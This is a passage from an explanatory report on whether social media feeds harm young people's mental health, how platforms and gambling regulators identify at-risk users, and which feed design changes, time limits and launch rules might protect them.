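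The pattern in the table could also appear without the apps affecting anyone's mood. A teenager who spends a dull Sunday alone may watch more YouTube and feel less close to friends, while one who is making plans for the evening may send more WhatsApp messages and feel closer to them. The analysis accounted for the previous day's mood, but not for what happened during the day. Allcott and colleagues tried standard non-experimental methods on their own data, including designs that compare people with themselves over time. They found that the methods were biased in unpredictable directions and that some got the direction of the effect wrong.

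The effects were also small. For a typical participant, about 97 extra minutes of use in a day went with a fall of 1.2 points in happiness on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a teenager as negatively affected if the fall was greater than about 0.75 points. The average fall was larger than that, which partly explains why so many teenagers were counted. If the effects are causal, most teenagers were mildly harmed, rather than a few being severely harmed.

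The people affected may also change over time. In *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024), 297 teenagers completed two three-week diaries, six months apart, covering Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp. Their usual level of happiness correlated at 0.73 between the two periods, but the estimated effect of social media on their happiness correlated at only 0.11. Only 3% showed a negative effect on happiness in both periods. The averages and spreads in the paper imply that about 3% or 4% would be expected by chance if the two periods were unrelated. For self-esteem, 9% showed a negative effect both times, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

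The first Covid-19 lockdown fell between the two diaries and the questions about use changed, so the true effects may be more stable than this. Pouwels and colleagues also note that measurement error would lower the correlations. Even so, a school that used one three-week diary to select pupils for help would select mostly different pupils if it repeated the diary six months later. In the second diary, social media had a slightly more positive effect on the happiness of the teenagers who had been unhappiest in the first than on other teenagers' happiness.

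### Concentrated harm or small effects?

Those who believe that harm is concentrated argue that we should expect a small average effect if social media helps some people and hurts others. The psychologist Twenge adds that averages often mix very different kinds of use. She criticises a well-known 2019 paper from Oxford for counting television and even owning a computer as screen time, and cites British research in which girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media had three times the risk of depression. Children and Screens' *Social Media Youth Mental Health Research at a Glance* (2026) also concludes that social media contributes to poor mental health in young people, particularly when use is heavy, though it isn't the only cause. The strongest support comes from experiments, in which the same posts cheered some teenagers but upset those prone to comparing themselves with others,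 and young women appeared to benefit most from leaving Instagram.

Sceptics reply that differences between people are normal and aren't evidence of harm on their own. Vuorre and colleagues argue that researchers should identify and test the traits that explain the differences, and should not describe correlations in diary data as effects. The psychologist Candice Odgers points out that young people who are already struggling may use social media more, or differently, which would link it to depression even if the platforms were harmless. She also worked on a 2019 diary study, led by Michaeline Jensen, which found that teenagers felt no worse on days when they spent more time on social media. *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* (Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues, 2024) reports that most studies tracking teenagers' moods during the day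 have also found no link between mood and social media use. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) object that popular books and documentaries present much stronger claims as settled science.

The sceptics are right about most of the evidence on heavy use. The threefold risk of depression among heavy users could arise because depressed girls spend more time online, and the Facebook and Instagram trials found no clear difference between heavier and lighter users. The sceptics' case is weaker for people with a diagnosed condition. Fassi, Thomas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social media use and internalising symptoms in clinical and community adolescent samples* that most research on teenagers has studied the general population and overlooked clinical groups. The average effect among schoolchildren could be near zero even if feeds seriously harmed the few who have anorexia.

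Testing that possibility would take far fewer people than studying the average user. Researchers could recruit patients with eating disorders, remove dieting and appearance-focused videos from the feeds of a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' symptoms over several months. If such videos worsened symptoms by half a standard deviation, a trial of about 125 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

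## Can platforms identify users at risk, and should they?

A platform that wanted to protect people at risk would first have to find them among its users. Researchers testing a safer feed can recruit patients through a clinic, but most of a platform's at-risk users haven't told it about their condition, so it would have to guess from their behaviour. A guess about someone's mental health can be wrong, unwelcome or open to abuse. A platform that doesn't guess has to treat everyone alike, either leaving people at risk with the ordinary feed or imposing protections on millions of people who don't need them.

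### Depression, ADHD and compulsive use

Strümke and colleagues trace attempts to detect mental illness from language back to a 1982 study that distinguished patients with depression from patients with paranoia by their speech. By 2014, researchers had built models that could distinguish Twitter users with depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or seasonal affective disorder from other users. Later studies added text messages and sensor readings from smartphones. Passing emotional states proved harder to recognise than lasting traits, so a platform might learn that someone is prone to depression without knowing how they feel on a given night.

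These models are less useful in practice than they sound, because researchers rarely have clinical diagnoses to train them on and often rely instead on online behaviour that seems typical of a condition. A model trained on people who write publicly about their depression, for example, may miss those who keep it to themselves. Strümke and colleagues cite researchers who found that such models perform poorly outside the data they were built on, and who warned against using them for clinical decisions. The models are also harder to apply to short-video apps, where many users never write anything.

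ADHD isn't among the conditions in that review. An app can easily record rapid swiping and abandoned videos, but it would need data from people with and without a diagnosis to tell whether these are signs of ADHD or boredom.

Compulsive use shows up only weakly in usage records, judging by the study of 107 TikTok users and Facebook's comparison of survey answers with its logs. Gambling companies have much more experience detecting compulsive behavior from customer records, and several countries legally require them to do so.

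### What gambling companies look for

Users at risk should be relatively easy to identify in online gambling, because operators record every bet and deposit, and losing money is a more direct sign of harm than watching videos. PwC's *Remote gambling research* (2017) concluded that the industry could accurately detect problem gamblers with 22 markers and could calculate a first risk score from one week of data.

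Five large operators later agreed on nine markers, including late-night gambling, failed deposits and more frequent deposits. In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) explain that each marker scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 leads to some kind of intervention. (Griffiths's model of addiction also underlies the Bergen scale.) Some markers use a fixed threshold, such as 20 deposits in 28 days. Others compare players with their own past, such as whether yesterday's deposit was 2.5 times their six-month average.

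The French gambling regulator, the ANJ, has published its own formulas. ANJ's *Algorithme d'identification des joueurs excessifs* (2026) gives players points for "chasing", which means making at least three deposits in a row within 24 hours:

Points = 2 × (1 − hours between first and third deposit / 24)

One indicator gives three deposits 1.83 points if they are made within two hours and 1 point if they are spread over twelve. Another divides a player's losses by their average deposit, because the regulator doesn't know what anyone can afford. Someone who loses €200 in deposits of €10 has lost 20 deposits, while someone who loses €2,000 in deposits of €500 has lost only four. Both indicators are meant to measure loss of control rather than total spending. The equivalent for a feed might be how often a person closes the app and reopens it within a few minutes.

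In Britain, monitoring is a condition of an operator's licence. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* rule requires operators to track at least seven kinds of indicator from the moment a customer opens an account:

- how much the customer spends
- patterns in that spending
- time spent gambling
- gambling behaviour, such as chasing losses
- what the customer tells the company
- use of tools such as deposit limits
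- account indicators, such as failed deposits

Operators must also act on what they find. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) describes escalating responses, from pop-up messages and phone calls to compulsory spending limits, a block on bonuses and, finally, closing the account. Operators must have automated processes to respond quickly to strong signs of harm, but a member of staff has to review each case and the customer can contest the decision.

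The Commission can fine operators that breach these duties. In March 2025 it fined a bookmaker about £0.7 million, according to *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025). Among other failings, the bookmaker had not identified that a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days was possibly at risk.

### How well the models work

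Auer and Griffiths matched the gambling records of 945 online casino players with their answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-item questionnaire. Of these players, 26% scored 8 or more, which indicates probable problem gambling. The better of two models had an AUC of 0.729, so it would give a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other player about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested the model on only about 189 players, so its true AUC could plausibly be from 0.64 to 0.82.

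The problem gamblers had deposited less in the previous month than the other players (€432 compared with €631) and gambled on fewer days. But they made more deposits per session and lost more on each day they gambled. Their totals were probably lower because nearly half had taken a break from gambling during the month, compared with 12% of the others. A company that looked only for its heaviest users would have missed many of the problem gamblers. Hours of use are a similarly poor guide to compulsive scrolling.

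A longer account history doesn't necessarily make models better at identifying at-risk users. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites and linked their answers to their accounts. Models that used 30 days of behaviour performed about as well as models that used six months, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.75. According to a University of Sydney summary with the same title, the models detected 65% to 76% of high-risk customers and correctly classified 71% to 84% of the rest as not high-risk. Between a third and a half of the customers they flagged were at high risk.

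Commercial suppliers report much more impressive figures. Ghaharian and colleagues list claims of more than 80%, 87% and more than 90% accuracy, but explain why these figures alone mean little. If 10% of customers have a problem, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate. Companies also define risk differently, and nobody independently reviews their claims.

Some models avoid questionnaires by predicting which players will exclude themselves from a gambling site. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* found that such models worked reasonably well in other countries and with other operators. However, Auer and Griffiths argue that self-exclusion is a poor proxy for problem gambling, because many problem gamblers never exclude themselves and many self-excluders have no gambling problem. In one study they describe, about half of the players who excluded themselves did so within a week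 of opening an account. Questionnaires measure problem gambling more directly but still don't diagnose it, a limitation that *Online Gambling Detection Systems* finds throughout this research.

### Whether detection helps anyone

However accurate a model is, it is useful only if the pop-up or phone call that follows helps the user. Ghaharian and colleagues say it is still largely unknown whether these systems are effective. The Gambling Commission tells operators to test what works, and its guidance cites research in which personalised feedback made messages more effective. The Commission also requires operators to check that they contact at least as many customers as the rate of problem gambling would suggest, but an operator could meet that target while contacting the wrong people.

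French operators identified 89,000 excessive gamblers in 2025, up from 31,000 in 2024 (ANJ, 2026), but there is no clear sign that players are better off. The regulator's algorithm flagged 600,000 players in the second half of 2025, or 8.7% of those registered, and 300,000 of these were clear cases. The regulator also found that the number of problem gamblers had been growing faster than the number of gamblers since 2023. These figures don't measure whether contacting players changed their behaviour. To find out, operators could phone a randomly chosen half of newly flagged players and compare the two halves' losses over the next six months. The regulator receives data from all licensed operators, so it might also be able to check whether players had moved to another site.

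Flagged players accounted for 60% of French operators' revenue from registered players, or €1.2 billion. That is about €2,000 per flagged player, compared with roughly €130 for each of the others. The share is high partly because the algorithm uses losses to decide whom to flag. But *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, a review of earlier research, also found that spending was highly concentrated among a very small percentage of players. The law therefore requires operators to identify their most profitable customers and reduce the revenue they earn from them.

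### One million users

At-risk users would be statistically harder to identify on a social media platform than in a casino because they are likely to make up a smaller share of users. Ghaharian and colleagues cite an estimate that 16% of people who gamble on online casino games or slots have a gambling problem. For a social media feed, 3% is a reasonable illustrative figure because it is close to Facebook's published estimate of problematic use.

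Suppose a platform with 1,000,000 users has a test that detects 80% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24,000 | 97,000 | 121,000 |
| Not flagged | 6,000 | 873,000 | 879,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 24,000 of the 121,000 flagged users, about 20%, are at risk. The test is still informative, because a flagged user is more than six times as likely to be at risk as the average user.

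The share of flagged users who are truly at risk depends heavily on how common the problem is. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) puts problematic internet use at 6% to 7% of the world's population. At 6%, about 34% of flagged users would be at risk, compared with 60% at the casino rate of 16%.

It also depends on having a better test than those researchers have built for gambling. If a platform matched the highest sensitivity and specificity in the Australian study, 76% and 84%, it would flag 178,000 of the million users, and only 13% of those flagged would be at risk. *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Murch, French and Kairouz, 2025) found that Canadian gamblers would consider a system ready for use at about 74% sensitivity and 69% specificity.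 A test that just met this standard would flag 319,000 of the million users, and 93% of the flags would be wrong. The gamblers might have asked for higher accuracy if they had seen how many flags would be wrong when few users are at risk.

Platforms would also repeat the test. If it ran every month and its errors were independent, 72% of the users who aren't at risk would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice the share would be lower, because the test would tend to flag the same people again. Still, a false alarm rate that seems tolerable for one test can be far too high for continuous monitoring.

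### How much error is acceptable

A 20% chance of being right is enough for some responses and far too low for others. Suppose a measure brings a user at risk a gain of G and costs anyone else a loss of L. It does more good than harm on average if the chance that the user is at risk is greater than

L / (G + L)

The gains and losses in the table are invented. Flagged users have a 20% chance of being at risk, and unflagged users have a 0.7% chance (6,000 out of 879,000).

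| Response | G | L | Chance needed | Worth it for flagged users? | Worth it for unflagged users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning autoplay off, with one tap to restore it | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Pausing the feed every 15 minutes | 20 | 1 | 4.8% | Yes | No |
| Locking the app at night | 40 | 20 | 33% | No | No |

If turning autoplay off does almost no harm to people who aren't at risk, the platform should do it for everyone and doesn't need the test. The test is most useful for the pause, which is too annoying to impose on everyone but justified for people at higher risk. Locking the app helps each person at risk more than the other two measures do, but it harms four people for every one it helps, and the total harm is about twice the total benefit.

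The platform could justify stronger measures by requiring stronger evidence. Suppose it raised the cut-off until the test detected only 30% of people at risk but wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. It would then flag 18,700 people, of whom 48% would be at risk, and the lock would be worth imposing on them. But it would miss 21,000 of the 30,000 people at risk. The British ladder similarly reserves its most severe steps for customers with the strongest signs of harm.

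Human review can correct some errors, but it takes a lot of time. At five minutes per case, reviewing 121,000 flags would take about 10,000 hours. A platform with a billion users would need around 10 million hours, or more than 5,000 people working full-time for a year. Reviewers would also need information that isn't in the log. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that identical gambling can carry very different risks depending on a person's income, debts and state of mind.

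### Inferring a health condition

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats health information as a special category of data that companies may process only on limited grounds. On 4 October 2024, in a case about an online pharmacy called Lindenapotheke, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this category includes data from which someone could infer a health condition, so the rule can apply to a company that never asks about health. Brooks notes in *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* that it applies even if the company doesn't intend to make the inference. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* describes similar reasoning in a case about Meta's use of browsing data.

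A risk score for depression or compulsive use would probably need special justification. ANJ's *Guide relatif aux traitements des données personnelles* (2026), which the regulator wrote with the French data protection authority, says that identifying someone as an excessive gambler may count as processing health data, because it could reveal an addiction. The guide names two possible grounds, explicit consent and an important public interest, and gives preventing excessive gambling as an example of the second. A gambling company can also point to its legal duty to identify such players. A social media company would need a comparable ground or users' consent, and the users who consented might not be the ones who needed help.

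The law could discourage protective uses of data more than harmful ones. A column labelled "risk of eating disorder" is plainly sensitive. An embedding may contain some of the same information, but without a label the legal problem is easier to overlook. The court's test is broad and might also cover an ordinary viewing history, since a month of watching videos that promote anorexia suggests something about the viewer's health.

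The EU's rules on sensitive data may change. The European Commission has proposed a reform that would let sensitive data remain in AI systems if removing it would be disproportionate, according to the campaign network EDRi (2026). In a later draft, the EU's member states dropped other parts of the proposal, including changes to the definition of personal data and to the rules on automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

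### Labels and misuse

A risk score can harm people even if it is legal. The 97,000 people flagged by mistake could receive a message implying that they have an addiction, and those flagged correctly might not want such a message on their phone. The University of Sydney's summary recommends using scores to offer proportionate support, not to label customers as problem gamblers. The Gambling Commission reports that customers often respond better to information about their own behaviour than to instructions. For example, a platform could tell someone that they have watched past midnight four times this week, which is accurate whether or not they have a problem.

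A more serious objection is that companies could misuse a list of people who find it hard to stop, because those people are also easy to sell to. Strümke and colleagues describe a leaked Facebook document, reported by The Australian, about identifying users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure". They say the document showed an interest in helping advertisers reach young people when they wanted to feel good about their bodies or lose weight. In one of the Gambling Commission's enforcement examples, a company kept offering bonuses to a customer who had told it about a recent bereavement and a struggle with gambling.

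French law, according to the ANJ's guide, lets an operator use its file on excessive gamblers to stop sending them offers but not to send them new ones. The distinction is sensible, although an outsider would find it hard to check how a company uses a risk score internally. The EU's AI Act also restricts exploiting some vulnerabilities.

A regulator can depend less on companies by building its own model. The University of Amsterdam's *Open source model provides new insight into risky gambling behaviour* (2026) describes one trained on every bet at 13 Dutch online casinos over two years. Charles de Leau, who developed it with two professors, obtained the data through a legal provision that nobody else had used. The Dutch regulator published the model in August 2026 and can now compare its scores with those of the casinos.

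Companies can learn to game a formula once it is published. A French operator that wanted fewer players flagged could encourage players to deposit larger amounts less often. The players' scores for chasing and lost deposits would fall even if they lost just as much money.

### Protection without a list of vulnerable people

One response to the privacy objection is on-device inference, in which the user's phone calculates the risk score and never sends it to the company. The phone could then turn off autoplay or suggest a break. This would make it harder for the company to sell the score or use it for advertising. But the company could still calculate its own score from the viewing history it holds, and it might notice which phones had stopped requesting autoplay. Regulators would also find it harder to check whether the system worked.

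Users could instead say that they want help. In the Australian study, adding two survey answers to the account data raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85, and most of the improvement came from asking people how satisfied they were with their gambling. A platform could similarly ask users how satisfied they are with the time they spend on its feed, which would be less intrusive than asking about a diagnosis. However, the customers were answering a research survey, and they might answer less honestly, or not at all, if an unhappy answer led to a spending limit. Ghaharian and colleagues also note that few gamblers use voluntary tools, and that it is unclear whether those who do are the ones who need them most.

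A platform could also respond to behaviour without classifying the user. It could offer a break to someone who has reopened the app for the fifth time since midnight, then delete its record of the episode the next day. Similarly, under the British guidance, operators aren't expected to screen every customer for illness or bereavement, but they are expected to act on what they know. Because vulnerability can be temporary, responding to the moment often makes more sense than applying a lasting label, and deleting the record leaves less data to leak or misuse. This approach can't detect a slow change over months, though, and a night-shift worker relaxing at 4 a.m. would get the same offer as someone who is desperate to sleep.

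Protecting everyone avoids having to guess who is at risk and label them. But Ghaharian and colleagues explain that universal limits in gambling tend either to disrupt people who don't need them or to be so loose that many people who do need them never reach them. On the invented platform, extending a measure from flagged users to everyone else would reach 6,000 more people at risk and 873,000 who aren't. As a rough rule, that is worthwhile only if the measure helps each person at risk at least 146 times as much as it bothers each of the others. An autoplay setting that anyone can reverse with one tap might be worth extending, but a compulsory time limit almost certainly wouldn't be.

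## Which changes to feeds could protect users at risk?

Most of the changes that companies and researchers have tried apply to everyone who uses a feed, so nobody has to identify who is at risk. Tests of these changes have mostly measured engagement, political attitudes or general wellbeing. They usually report averages, and few give separate results for people prone to compulsive use.

### Ranking by what people say they want

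Meta's survey for Reels asks how well a video matched a viewer's interests. A platform could instead ask whether viewers were glad to have seen a clip, and add the predicted answers to its ranking formula:

Score = predicted engagement + w × predicted survey answer

Suppose answers run from −1 (regret) to +1 (glad), and the feed ranks each video by its engagement score plus w times its predicted answer. A cliffhanger has an engagement score of 0.30 and a predicted answer of −0.2, while a cooking clip has an engagement score of 0.20 and a predicted answer of +0.4. The cooking clip ranks higher once w exceeds about 0.17.

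In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) recommend that platforms aim for long-term value to users, partly by using surveys. They say companies rely more on engagement data because it is much cheaper to collect in bulk. They want minors to get a feed designed for long-term value by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform knows too little about what benefits them.

People's considered choices can differ sharply from what engagement ranking shows them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds curated by young adults with a feed that maximised engagement. The curated feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants tended to put the engagement feed's top posts lower in their own feeds. However, people may want to look responsible when they choose news,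 and the comparison doesn't show that they would have been happier with their own selection.

A model that predicts survey answers from viewing logs can't distinguish between two viewers with identical logs. If one would answer +1 and the other −1, the model predicts 0 for both. To tell them apart, the platform would have to ask each of them directly and give their own answers extra weight.

Companies can also aim for retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes how YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but long-term retention rose. Adding watch time was therefore an improvement on using clicks alone, although watch time can reward compulsive viewing. Retention has a similar weakness, since people with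 a compulsive habit also keep coming back.

Other designs let users give instructions, such as *Bonsai* (2025), which lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues held design workshops with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The participants wanted more explicit control and ways to explain the context of their reactions to the system. For example, someone might comment on a friend's post about self-harm out of concern, without wanting to see more posts like it.

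Few people use the existing controls. According to Chapman and Steinberg, only 0.029% of Instagram users pressed "Not Interested" between November 2023 and April 2024. A survey question in the feed can reach people who would never look for a button.

### Limiting repetition

A diversity rule lowers a clip's score if the feed has recently shown similar ones. A simple version is

Adjusted score = score − 0.05 × (number of similar clips among the last 20)

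If dieting clips score 0.30 for a user and everything else scores 0.20, the rule removes the dieting clips' advantage once two of the last 20 clips were about dieting. The feed then settles at about 10% dieting clips. Without the rule, it would show only dieting clips until they ran out.

TikTok says in its European risk assessment that it spreads out videos on certain topics, including extreme dieting and mental health. Chapman and Steinberg point out that the assessment gives few details about how well such measures work.

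A limit of this kind mainly helps people whose feeds are saturated with harmful videos. A cap of one in 50 would have allowed the average patient in the Melbourne study about 117 videos promoting eating disorders in a month, but half of the patients received 13 or fewer. The cap would therefore have made no difference to a typical patient, though it would have helped the patient whose feed was 20% such videos.

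There is some evidence that people accept more varied feeds. In a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky, more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable (Northwestern University, 2026). The effects on users' own behaviour were modest. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers were mainly interested in political discussion, so the result may not apply to dieting clips.

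### A six-month trial of alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest relevant trial, recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension. Before Facebook, Reddit or X displayed a feed, the extension sent the top 30 to 50 items to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. The other three added news or political posts meant to appeal across party lines or challenge stereotypes.

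| Outcome | Average effect of the alternatives |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.03 standard deviations |
| Reported experiences on the platforms | Slightly worse |
| Wellbeing | No detectable effect |

The trial shows that a platform can change its ranking substantially without people spending much less time on it, but it provides little evidence about users at risk. None of the five rankings targeted compulsive use or body image, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, so a simple comparison of their answers would reliably detect only changes in wellbeing of about 0.10 standard deviations or more. That threshold is larger than the gain from leaving Facebook in the 2020 deactivation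 trial. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would make the comparison more precise.

### Pushing harmful videos down with a language model

Platforms usually detect harmful posts with classifiers that need many labelled examples, so a new dangerous challenge can spread before the classifier can detect it. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, instead use a language model to compare every pair of videos in a batch and judge which, if either, is more harmful. A video gains points when the model picks it as more harmful, and the videos with the fewest points rank first. Engineers can adapt the method to a new kind of harm by adding a definition or a few examples to the instructions.

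Oak and colleagues tested the method without real users, on simulated feeds of 20 YouTube videos, using a text description of each video. In feeds where 10% of the videos were harmful, they report that the share of harmless videos among the first five rose from 70.5% to 90.5%, compared with 83% using OpenAI's moderation tool. But with only two harmful videos in 20, a random order would already give an average of about 90% harmless videos in the first five. This makes the reported improvement hard to interpret, although the language model did better than the moderation tool.

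Moving harmful videos to the bottom of a feed would protect the heaviest scrollers least, because someone who watches all 20 videos would still see them. Someone who stops after five might avoid them. To protect the heaviest scrollers, the platform would have to drop the lowest-ranked videos.

Another obstacle is the number of queries the method needs. A batch of 20 videos contains 190 pairs, and the method checks each pair in both orders, which takes 380 queries. An hour of thirty-second clips, or six batches, would need about 2,280. A platform could avoid most of these queries by rating each video once and reusing the rating for everyone, but then the rating couldn't reflect what is harmful to a particular person.

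### Chronological feeds

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows. Lingering on a dieting clip does not bring up more like it, and the feed can run out. Someone who follows 100 accounts that each post once a day will reach the end of a day's posts after 100. The design also rewards frequent posting, because an account that posts 20 times a day takes up 20 times as much of the feed as one that posts once.

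During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, according to a summary by Stray and colleagues. In a later trial on X, switching users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but did not change hostility between the parties.

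But chronological feeds can increase the share of political and untrustworthy content and expose users to relatively more abuse, according to Moehring and colleagues, who draw on the 2020 experiment and research on Twitter. These feeds can also reduce engagement, and people often switch back to algorithmic feeds if they can.

Lower engagement could mean that compulsive users found it easier to stop or that people who had been enjoying the feed became bored, and the political results can't show which. The effect of a chronological feed on someone with an eating disorder would depend on whom she follows. If she follows 30 fitness accounts, her feed will be full of fitness posts. Moehring and colleagues argue that platforms don't have to choose between chronological feeds and today's engagement-based ones, because they can personalise a feed for other goals.

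### Autoplay, breaks and resets

Turning autoplay off makes the user decide whether to watch each new clip. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this would give the reflective "system 2" a chance to leave as soon as it had had enough. If it always took that chance, the two viewers from the earlier example would change as follows:

| | Clips per session | Clips without autoplay | Benefit per session | Benefit without autoplay |
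|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 6 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| Viewer B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Both viewers are better off, and the more compulsive one gains more. But if the company had equal numbers of each type, engagement would fall by 42%, so the company would reject the change if it tested only for engagement. The figures are an upper limit on the benefit, because tapping for the next clip can also become a habit.

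People can also ignore suggestions to take a break. TikTok shows some users a video suggesting one, and an internal study found that 91% watched less than five seconds of it, according to Chapman and Steinberg. According to a company document, the reason was "very low friction", meaning that users could easily skip the video.

A feed reset clears the history behind a person's recommendations. It might help someone who has recovered from an illness but still gets videos about it. But the January 2026 audit of new TikTok accounts suggests that the feed could return to its old state within about a week if the person still lingers on the same videos.

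### Do time limits help?

Asking people to limit their social media use often fails because they exceed the limits. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments at Carleton University in Canada with more than 870 young adults. In the first three, participants averaged nearly three hours of social media a day, and the researchers told some of them to limit their three most-used social apps to 30 minutes a day. Phone records show that those participants cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. Across all four experiments, most people exceeded their limits even with daily reminders, and their mental health did not improve.

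Because so few people complied, these experiments are stronger evidence against telling people to cut back than against cutting back itself. Three earlier trials, the first led by the psychologist Melissa Hunt in 2018, found that time limits reduced depression among students who started with more symptoms. Students in the first two trials used social media for only about an hour a day, so they had to cut back much less to meet a 30-minute limit.

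Limits that a parent or the platform enforces may be easier to keep. The UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) tested a 15-minute daily limit, a 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. curfew, and complete removal of social media apps among 13- to 17-year-olds. ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports that all three groups in the month-long pilot of 309 households described better sleep and concentration. The curfew was the easiest to maintain and improved sleep most consistently, while removing the apps disrupted teenagers' social lives most. The study relied on interviews and wasn't designed to show whether the restrictions caused the improvements, which might partly reflect what families hoped to see.

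In a legal settlement in August 2026, Meta agreed to impose a default limit of two hours a day on users under 18, along with a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General. Researchers estimated the effect by applying these rules to past records of American teenagers' app use. Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, gives their results:

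| | Facebook and Instagram only | Five major platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers affected by the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use blocked on a heavy day | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users affected by the night block | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Use blocked on a very late night | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Meta's two apps accounted for only 19.7% of use across the five platforms, so most teenagers could spend hours on social media without reaching Meta's limit. The researchers describe their estimates of how many teenagers the limit would affect as upper bounds. Teenagers could also move to another app when Meta's apps lock, which would reduce the effect on total use.

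The night block would affect far more teenagers than the daily limit would. It would remove fewer minutes, but those minutes come when most teenagers should be asleep. It also doesn't rely on long use as a sign of a problem, although it would interrupt a teenager messaging a friend for support as well as one who couldn't stop scrolling.

### Why optional tools reach few people

Chapman and Steinberg's report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute has the best figures on how many people use platforms' safety tools. Most of these figures come from documents released in lawsuits.

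| Tool | On by default? | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily screen-time reminders | Yes | 77% to 91% |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | No | About 1.5% |
| TikTok sleep reminders | No | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Instagram break reminders | No | 0.4% |
| Instagram parental supervision, US minors | No | 0.38% |

Before Meta launched its break reminders, it forecast that 99% of teenagers would not use them. It also expected the reminders to have no effect on revenue or time spent.

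Lack of interest can't fully explain these numbers. In TikTok's own research, between 20% and 59% of users wanted more tools to manage their time, but only 37% knew such tools existed. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings. By contrast, most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set meaningful limits when researchers guided them through the steps.

Even if people at risk were ten times as likely as the average user to turn on TikTok's breaks, only about 15% of them would do so. A default can reach nearly everyone, but it won't necessarily change what they do. For example, TikTok's reminders reach most users, but users can dismiss them and keep using the app.

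TikTok also limited how effective its tools could be. Companies often test new features against a guardrail metric, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. The documents indicate that TikTok's managers initially allowed screen-time tools to reduce use by at most 5%, even among minors and excessive users. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app. For a teenager at that threshold, a 5% cut would remove 12 minutes a day and leave almost four hours.

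An expert for the plaintiffs says that, in tests, the tools reduced minors' time in the app by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Users whom TikTok believed to be under 15 averaged about 104 minutes a day, so a 10-minute reduction would be nearly 10% for them. The result may therefore apply to heavier users, or TikTok may have relaxed the guardrail that limits how far time in the app can fall. In either case, such a guardrail works against a tool meant to reduce that time.

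### A launch rule that protects a small group

Guardrails, which limit how much a ranking change can worsen a measure, could protect users instead. Meta has used one for safety, but plaintiffs cite documents showing that it let changes worsen safety by 0.24% for teenagers and only 0.1% for users in general. Chapman and Steinberg read this as a greater tolerance for harm to teenagers. Another possible reason is that Meta set a looser limit for teenagers to avoid false alarms, because their results were less precise. If teenagers made up 17% of the people in a test, their results would be about 2.4 times as imprecise as the results for everyone in it. Meta could have avoided the false alarms by testing more teenagers instead.

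A stricter rule would require a change to pass two tests:

1. It must improve average wellbeing across all users.
2. For every group that the company named in advance, the results must rule out an average loss greater than a set limit.

For the second test, the company calculates

Lower bound = estimated effect − 1.645 × standard error

and launches only if the bound is above the limit. The multiplier gives 95% confidence that the true effect isn't worse than the bound.

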